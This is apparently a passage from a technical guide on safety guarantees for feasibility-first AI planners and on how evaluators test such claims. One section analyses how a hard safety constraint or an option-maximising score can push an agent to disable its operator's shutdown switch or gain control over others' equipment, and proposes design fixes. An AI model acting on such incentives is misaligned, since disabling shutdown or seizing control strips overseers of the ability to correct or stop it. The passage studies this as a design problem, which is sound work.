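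It is difficult to build a model that includes everything that could happen but still excludes enough for some policy to pass. If the model allows that any message could provoke some reader to violence, a strict check will reject every policy that sends messages. Martinez Suñe, defending the approach, points out that the specification can limit the probability of harm rather than require a failure rate of zero. This lets some policies pass, but the designer then has to justify the probabilities.

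Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that sufficiently accurate models may be impossible. First, the model can include uncertainty about itself. Second, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. Third, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The third reply is the weakest, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the agent might do under its policy. People may also be unable to inspect the system's own model.

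Poor models also harm planners that score predicted futures. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation or execution. But only designs that offer a guarantee need a sound over-approximation, meaning a model that includes every relevant possibility.

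A guarantee depends on the model being accurate, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a backup system when they appear. One commenter, who supported monitoring AI systems as they run, overlooked this dependence when arguing that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) observes that existing methods need an accurate model, need fully known dynamics or fail to scale, and that such assumptions fail in open-ended settings. Delgrange proposes updating the verification as the agent learns. For example, a warehouse robot might predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the verifier would mark it as uncertified because the robot has too little data about forklifts there. The paper is a research agenda and has not yet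 shown that the method works in an open environment.

### Keeping options open and gaining control

A feasibility-first agent must always have an admissible continuation, which can give it a reason to take control. Suppose an agent runs a power grid under the hard constraint that supply never fails, but an operator can switch the agent off, which would cause supply to fail. If a robust check treats the operator as a disturbance, every state in which the operator can use the switch is non-viable. If the agent can disable the switch first, every admissible plan includes disabling it.

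An agent that scores futures may also disable the switch, since being switched off would end its reward, but a large enough penalty for disabling it could prevent this. No penalty can change the decision under the hard constraint, so the designer has to make shutdown admissible, for instance by adding a simple backup controller that keeps the power on. The designer has to think of this for every constraint that a human intervention could violate.

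An existential check, which requires only one safe continuation, puts less pressure on an agent to gain more options, because having 300 safe continuations is no better than having one. The pressure returns if the designer rewards the number or probability of safe futures, as with feasible-future mass. Control over other people's equipment might then raise the agent's score by giving it more ways to finish its task.

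Dima and colleagues suggest a criterion, disordering potential, that tends to favor leaving the agent fewer options. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. In a world without randomness, it equals the logarithm of the number of action sequences open to the agent. An action that leaves three sequences scores 1.1, and one that leaves 300 scores 5.7. Their agent would tend to prefer the first, whereas a planner that rewards options would prefer the second if the extra sequences are safe. Extra options help an agent recover from surprises, but they also increase the damage it can do if it malfunctions.

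A limited target weakens an agent's motive to seek control. Once the butler can expect to get the right number of apples, owning the market would not help it, whereas an agent that maximises apples could always use more resources to get more of them. The motive can return if the user demands near-certainty, which extra control can help to provide, or if the agent expects further tasks that it does not yet know. *Aspiration-based designs 2* raises the second case and leaves open how much power an agent should aim to keep when a task ends.

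## Testing a planner that claims a guarantee

When a supplier claims that a planner acts only from admissible futures, an evaluator deciding whether to accept the claim should first find out what the supplier is promising. The claim could refer to a proof that covers every disturbance or to a check of the next two steps.

### Six questions for the supplier

| Question | Weaker answer | What the claim then means |
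|---|---|---|
| Which constraint? | A budget for total violations | The system may break the rule within its budget |
| Over what horizon? | The next $H$ steps, with no condition on the last state | No violation for $H$ steps, but perhaps a dead end after that |
| Under which disturbances? | None, or typical ones | A safe future exists if nothing unusual happens |
| Relative to which policy? | Any policy, whether or not the system follows it | Some controller could stay safe, but perhaps not this one |
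| With what model? | A learned model with a known average error | The plan is admissible in the model |
| What if the set is empty? | The planner executes its best remaining candidate | The system acts from admissible futures when it finds any |

A test may check a weaker constraint than the one the planner claims to satisfy. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for learned policies that the evaluator can run but not inspect. In its experiments, an episode counts as unsafe only if its total safety cost exceeds 100. A policy can therefore pass while incurring some cost in every episode, so passing doesn't support a claim that a constraint holds at every step.

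The test also has to run longer than the planner's horizon. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives an example of a controller with a five-step horizon. It solves its first five planning problems, but the sixth has no solution, so a five-step test would miss the failure.

"Robust" means little until the supplier states how large the disturbances may be and what the controller knows when it acts. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) multiplies a basic set of disturbances by a factor $\alpha$ and lets the controller see the current state but not the coming disturbance. An evaluator can ask for the largest $\alpha$ that the guarantee covers. For example, a vehicle at speed 5, 12 metres from the wall, moves during four steps of full braking and stops with 2 metres to spare, so it can tolerate a slide of up to half a metre per step.

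Yang and colleagues conclude that feasibility depends on the state, the constraint and the policy together. If the guarantee is for one policy, the supplier has to establish it again after changing that policy.

Even if the answers to the other questions are satisfactory, a planner's guarantee can fail when no candidate passes the checks. In Nguyen and colleagues' robot method, if the filters reject every candidate, the robot executes the network's original proposal, which may lead to a dead end.

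### Comparing every action with the true viable set

On a small model, the evaluator can compute the viable set exactly and compare the planner's decision on every action with the correct one. In the vehicle example, using whole-number distances from 0 to 20 metres and speeds from 0 to 5 gives 126 states. With three actions in each state, there are 378 cases. The action leads to a viable state in 267 of them, leads to a dead end in 65, and takes the vehicle past the wall immediately in 46.

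| Check | Safe actions refused (of 267) | Dead ends admitted (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Next state must be viable | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps without a violation | 0 | 34 |
| Next state must have $v(v+1)/2$ metres of room | 40 | 0 |

The two-step check admits more than half of the dead ends. The cautious check in the last row is safe but rejects 15% of the safe actions, an error that can't be detected by counting crashes.

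This comparison can expose mistakes in the planner's logic and code, but it provides little evidence about whether the planner's sensors, learned model or solver will work on a larger system.

### Starting near the boundary

Far from the wall, even a poor check gives the right answer. At speed 5, every action is safe at 30 metres, so a first decision made there doesn't test the check. The evaluator should start tests just above and just below the distances where the correct answer changes, which at this speed are 10, 15 and 21 metres. At 9 metres, the planner should report that its set of safe actions is empty.

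Test runs that start on the boundary of the viable set also cover states that a proof may leave out. For example, the long-horizon guarantee of Boccia and colleagues covers regions inside the viable set, and they analyse the boundary separately.

### Searching for disturbances that empty the set

Random tests can miss a rare combination of disturbances. Suppose the vehicle brakes from 12 metres at speed 5, and on each of the four steps in which it moves, it has a 10% chance of sliding an extra metre. It crashes only if it slides at least three times, which happens in about one run in 270. An evaluator who chooses the slides can produce the crash in the first run. Slides on the first three steps put the vehicle at (0, 2), where the admissible set is empty, and it passes the wall one step later.

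*D4+* (2025) describes this approach, known as falsification. The evaluator defines a number that is negative when the system violates the constraint, such as the smallest distance to the wall during a run. An optimiser then varies the starting state and the disturbances to minimise that number. If it finds a negative value, the evaluator has a counterexample. If it finds none, a counterexample may still exist, because the optimiser may have stopped at a local minimum.

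For some systems, a search can rule out every counterexample to a given plan. Streif, Kögel and colleagues do this in *Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Constraint Satisfaction* for systems whose equations are polynomials or ratios of polynomials. They calculate the largest possible violation over all permitted disturbances and model parameters, but drop one of the mathematical conditions to make the problem linear. The easier problem includes every future the system could reach and some it could not. If none of these futures contains a violation, the plan is safe, but a violation may be a false alarm, occurring only in a future the system could not reach.

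### Making the model wrong on purpose

To test for model error, the evaluator changes the simulated system and leaves the planner's model unchanged. GS and colleagues scaled mass and friction by 0.75 and 1.25, and delayed actions by one, two or five steps. In their car task, one policy tolerated some random variation in the dynamics but was unreliable with delays. If the vehicle's brakes respond one step late at speed 5, it coasts 5 metres before it slows, so it needs 15 metres to stop instead of 10.

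The evaluator can search for the most damaging state here too. *Bilevel Programming for Analysis of Reduced Models* (Manum and Skogestad, 2010) uses optimisation to find the largest difference between a controller with a full model and one with a simplified model. The method applies to linear models with linear constraints and quadratic costs.

A failure refutes the guarantee only if the model error is within the range the supplier said the guarantee covers. Tests beyond that range are still useful because they show how much error the system tolerates in practice.

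### A fair comparison with a scorer

A feasibility-first planner may have few violations for reasons other than the order of checking and scoring. The evaluator should therefore also run a predict-then-evaluate planner with the same model, horizon and computing time. If the feasibility check takes half the time at each step, the predict-then-evaluate planner should use that time for a larger search.

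Both planners also need the same information about what happens after the forecast ends. If only the feasibility-first planner has the viable set, it will avoid dead ends that the scorer enters. That gain comes from having the viable set, not from checking feasibility first, because a scorer that gives $-\infty$ to plans ending in dead ends would avoid them too.

The planners should face the same starting states and disturbances. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, replays the same faults for each design and applies McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the designs had different outcomes. Suppose that in 1,000 matched episodes, both planners violate the constraint in 40, only the scorer does in 15, and only the feasibility-first planner does in 3. If the planners were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the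 time. If the same totals of 55 and 43 violations had come from separate sets of episodes, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

### Measures to report together

A planner can do well on any one of these measures and still be useless or unsafe:

| Measure | Definition | How a bad planner can do well on it |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Share of episodes in which the constraint fails at any step | Do nothing |
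| Task success | Share of episodes in which the system completes the task | Ignore the constraint |
| Interventions | Share of steps at which the check replaces an action | Permit everything |
| Safe actions refused | Share of safe actions that the check rejects | Permit everything |
| Dead ends admitted | Share of actions leading to dead ends that the check permits | Refuse everything |

The driving test by Pandya and colleagues shows why the last two should be considered together. GPT-5 with minimal thinking (2025) flagged 94% of the actions after which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) flagged only 3% of those actions, but it also flagged only 5% of the actions after which its own recovery policy crashed.

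An intervention rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was defined and which controller the filter was paired with. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) averages the share of steps at which the filter overrides the controller. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports the share of episodes with at least one intervention. If a filter overrides one step in every 100-step episode, its rate is 1% by the first definition and 100% by the second. Pandya and colleagues add that a high rate is not necessarily bad, since a good filter has to intervene often when the controller is weak.

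Sometimes the evaluator cannot tell whether an episode was safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) therefore reports confirmed safe successes as a share of all scored episodes and of those the evaluator could judge. With 60 confirmed safe successes, 20 unresolved episodes and 20 failures, the two figures are 60% and 75%.

### How early endings hide violations

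A system that stops sooner has less time to break a constraint. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' object-pickup tests, a comparison method reduced the average safety cost per episode by 44%, but its episodes were also 19% shorter, and the cost per step fell by 30%. Its success rate fell from 89.4% to 77.5%.

A policy that fails at its task may never reach the dangerous part of it. *SafeStage* (2026) warns of this in robot manipulation. When GS and colleagues added strong sensor noise to one policy's car task, violations fell from 19.5% of episodes to 13.8%, but task failures rose from zero to 80.7%. A lower violation rate therefore does not by itself show that a policy has become safer.

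GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the policy violates the safety limit or doesn't complete the task. Another of their car policies failed the task in 1.6% of episodes and violated the safety limit in 3.0%, and would have passed either test alone. Its combined failure rate was 4.6%, but the upper bound on that rate was 5.1%, just above the permitted 5%.

The combined rate does not show what went wrong, so the evaluator should also report how often each of the four combinations of task success or failure and safe or unsafe behaviour occurs. *MANIGUARD* (2026) does this for robot arms and also reports the share of runs in which the arm touches a task-relevant object, which shows when a robot stays safe by doing nothing.

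An episode can also stop after the system enters a dead end but before the violation happens. If it stops with the vehicle at (4, 4), for example, the log contains no violation. The evaluator should either check that the final state is viable or run the fallback plan until the system reaches a state where it can safely remain.

### What clean runs can establish

If the risk of a violation is $p$ per episode, the probability of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

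$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, 3,000 independent episodes without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the risk of a violation per episode. If the true risk were that high, a robot that ran 100 episodes a day would violate the constraint once every ten days on average. Smaller tests give much weaker bounds, and Gao and colleagues give 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

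The calculation requires independent episodes drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate. Gao and colleagues note that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Suppose the 3,000 episodes consist of 100 runs in each of 30 buildings, and each building causes a violation either in every run or in none. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5%. GS and colleagues reset their simulator and draw a new starting state and new noise for each episode to avoid such correlations.

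Testing several conditions also needs more data. To be 95% confident that the bounds hold at all nine noise levels, the evaluator can divide the 5% chance of error by nine. A bound of 0.1% then requires about 5,200 episodes without a violation at each level, instead of 3,000.

Zero recorded violations may also mean that the detector missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it included and for how long. The same questions apply to planners. If a contact sensor misses half of all collisions, 3,000 episodes with no recorded collision give an upper bound of 0.2% on the collision rate.

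A guarantee covers every permitted starting state and every permitted disturbance, so a single violation under those conditions proves it false. Runs without a violation are not enough to establish it, because the next run may combine a starting state and disturbances that no earlier run tested. A claim about probability allows some violations. One violation in 3,000 episodes gives an upper bound of about 0.16% on the risk, which is compatible with a promised risk of at most 0.2%. To establish a guarantee, the supplier needs a mathematical proof or an exhaustive check, and the evaluator can then use tests to look for errors in its assumptions and in the code.

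### Symptoms and likely causes

When a planner fails a test, the pattern of results often suggests where to look for the cause. Yang and colleagues, for instance, trace the loss of a solution to either an imperfect policy or a badly designed constraint, and more training can fix only the policy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The set becomes empty even with an exact model and no disturbance | The forecast is too short, or the terminal set is not control invariant | Compare the permitted actions with the true viable set on a small model |
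| The set appears empty, but the stored plan still passes in simulation | The solver failed or ran out of time | Give it more time from the same state |
| The planner is safe in its own simulator but not elsewhere | The model is wrong | Compare predicted and actual states |
| Predictions are accurate, but violations occur while the planner reports an admissible plan | The code uses the wrong constraint, or the sensors miss obstacles | Measure the constraint independently |
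| Violations increase when the planner compares more candidates | The search exploits errors in the check | Test the chosen plans with a different model |
| The check reports that recovery is possible, but the fallback fails | The check assumes a better policy than the fallback | Simulate the actual fallback |
| Violations and task success are both low, and episodes are short | The system stops early | Count unfinished tasks as failures |
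| Violations and task success are both low, and the check refuses many safe actions | The safe set is too small | Reduce the margins in simulation and look for dead ends |
| Interventions and safe successes are both frequent | The main controller is weak, and the check may be working well | Run the controller without the check in simulation |
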